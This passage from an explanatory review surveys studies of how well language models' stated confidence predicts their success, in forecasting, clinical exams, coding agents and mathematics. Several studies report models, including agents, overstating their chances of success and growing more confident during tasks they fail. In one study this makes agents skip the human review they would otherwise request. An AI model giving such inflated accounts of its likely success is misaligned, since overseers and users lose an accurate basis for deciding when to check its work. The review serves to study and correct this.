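The next survey, Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best?*, covers spring 2026 and found little support for these techniques. None of 33 features had a statistically significant relation to a bot's score, and bots that averaged forecasts or made them more extreme did slightly worse, if anything. The survey can't isolate the effect of one step because it covers only about 40 bots, whose makers chose their own methods. Alur and colleagues provide better evidence on this point because they applied different steps to forecasts of the same questions, but they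 tested only one system.

A model's probability for an event is different from its confidence in that forecast. For example, a model can give a football team a 50% chance of winning and report high confidence in that estimate. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) asked models for both. The outcome a model rated most likely occurred in 49.8% of matches in the lowest confidence group and 73.1% in the highest. The paper ranked confidence scores separately for each model and prompt, so differences between models could not produce this gap.

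The confidence scores were therefore higher for the more predictable matches, but they were not calibrated probabilities that the forecasts were right. The models may simply have been more confident when one team was a clear favorite, which the forecast would already show.

### Clinical questions

The evidence for relying on stated confidence is much weaker in medicine. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (2025), Omar, Agbareia and colleagues gave twelve models 1,965 multiple-choice questions from five specialties, including psychiatry and general surgery. The less accurate models tended to be more confident. GPT-4o got 74% right with an average stated confidence of 63%, while the small open model Qwen2-7B got 46% right with an average of 76%.

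Confidence also differed little between each model's right and wrong answers. Across the twelve models, the average difference ranged from 0.6 percentage points to 5.4 points for GPT-4o.

*Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology* (Naderi, Safavi-Naini and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 300 questions in the style of a specialist exam. The best models (o1-preview, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) had Brier scores between 0.15 and 0.20 and an AUROC of about 0.6, not far above chance. All the models tended to be overconfident.

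GPT-4o was underconfident on one set of medical questions and overconfident on another, so a hospital couldn't apply a correction from either study to its own questions. Both studies used models that are now several generations old. In Cacioli's 2026 tests, the average AUROC was 0.750 in applied fields such as law and medicine, so current models may do better.

Neither study measured a medical decision. An exam question supplies the relevant facts and a short list of answers, while a doctor may not know which facts are missing. To find out whether a confidence score helps, researchers would have to compare the decisions of doctors who see the answer and its score with those of doctors who see only the answer.

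### Agents that predict their own success

An agent, a model that carries out a task with software tools, needs to estimate its chance of success before it acts. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tests such estimates in three experiments on programming tasks.

In the first, models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families predicted whether they could solve each of 1,140 short tasks. The prompt warned that failure would have very serious consequences. All the models were still overconfident, but most did better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from the ones they couldn't. More capable models were not generally better at this, although successive Claude models did improve. The researchers turned hidden reasoning off, because a reasoning model could have solved the task before making its prediction.

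**Learning from failure.** In the second experiment, the model received nine job offers in a row. For each one it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. Half of the jobs were ones the model could do, so the average profit per offer was

$$\frac{1}{2}\,(a_{\text{can}} - a_{\text{can't}})$$

where $a_{\text{can}}$ and $a_{\text{can't}}$ are the shares of feasible and infeasible jobs that it accepted. A model that accepts everything earns nothing, however well its scores rank the jobs. If it became stricter and accepted 65% of the feasible jobs and 35% of the others, it would earn 15 cents per offer.

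Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to be more selective. By the fifth offer it was accepting about half of the jobs, and its profits rose, although its AUROC did not. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many jobs and made almost no profit. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became more selective, but every model still overestimated its chances of success after the ninth offer.

The setup may have made learning easier than it would be in ordinary work. The prompt told the models that failing a job they had accepted was a sign of overconfidence. Most of the models were also given only jobs that either all the tested models could do or none could, which left out borderline cases.

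Barkan and colleagues found that a cutoff on the stated probability predicted nearly all of each model's decisions. They take this as evidence that models report their confidence reliably. But the models had to state the probability before the decision, so they could have based the decision on the number they had just written. The experiment shows that the two were consistent, but not whether both came from an earlier internal estimate.

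**Estimates during a task.** In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 realistic software problems with up to 70 tool calls per problem, and estimated their chance of success after every call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, even though they had more information about the problem. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

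The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early in the task and later fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on problems they failed to solve. For several of these models, AUROC improved significantly when they reviewed the submitted work.

**When an agent should ask.** Suppose an agent has a chance $p$ of doing a task correctly, a mistake costs $L$, and asking a person costs $a$ and prevents the mistake. The agent should ask when

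$$(1-p)\,L > a$$

If a mistake costs $100 and a review costs $10, the agent should ask for a review whenever $p$ is below 90%. An agent that states 95% will go ahead, because its expected loss seems to be $5. If such tasks succeed 70% of the time, the expected loss is $30.

A developer can correct for this by setting a stricter cutoff based on the agent's record, as long as the scores rank the tasks reasonably well. The results for the Sonnet models also suggest adding one check early on and another after the work is finished, which may catch more failures than the agent's running estimate. If confidence rises during failing tasks, a cutoff that would have stopped the agent at the tenth step may not stop it at the fiftieth.

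**Open problems in mathematics.** Newer and more capable models can have the same weakness. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis, each of which it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The researchers later excluded 13 problems, some because they had already been solved and others because they were stated incorrectly.

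For the remaining 87, the model's average stated chance of success was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. It solved nine, and the researchers checked the proofs by computer. The model's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.351, compared with 0.093 for always forecasting the actual success rate.

The model chose the problems itself, but that does not explain the shortfall. If its probabilities were calibrated, it would solve 60% of the problems it rated at 60%, even on a list that left out everything below 50%. The missing low scores do make AUROC harder to interpret, because the model may have correctly left many hopeless problems off the list.

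On the problems it did list, its AUROC was 0.714. It solved four of the 17 problems rated at 75% or higher and five of the other 70, so starting with the highest scores would have been a good use of limited computing time. With only nine successes, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.1. The successes were also not all independent, since one argument settled two related problems and another settled three.

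### What human users believe

A score can also fail because of how people interpret it. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people a model's answer with its explanation and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They compared these judgments with the model's internal confidence, which for multiple-choice questions came from token probabilities.

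When people read the models' usual explanations, they overestimated how often the answers were right. People were also worse than the models' internal scores at telling right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident but didn't make the answers more accurate.

The researchers then reworded the explanations to express the model's internal confidence. This improved people's estimates and helped them recognize wrong answers. The method works only if the confidence score is good. If a model stated 95% confidence in every answer, explanations worded to match would not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

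In *Quantifying uncert-AInty* (2025), Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University asked people and chatbots to estimate their performance before and after tasks such as answering trivia questions and identifying drawings. The chatbots' estimates were typically at least as accurate as people's, according to the summary by Barkan and colleagues, but many chatbots were more overconfident after the task than before it. Unlike people, the chatbots, especially ChatGPT and Gemini, often failed to adjust their estimates based on how they had done.

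This difference could mislead users who treat a chatbot like a colleague. When a colleague finishes a task and still sounds sure, the listener can usually assume that nothing went obviously wrong. A chatbot's confidence may be much weaker evidence of that.

Overconfident advice can still improve decisions. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people that tested two assistants based on GPT-4 Turbo, one of which was deliberately made overconfident. Access to either assistant made forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate than access to a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions. People may have benefited from the assistants' information and arguments as much as from their probabilities, so the improvement alone doesn't show that those probabilities were reliable.
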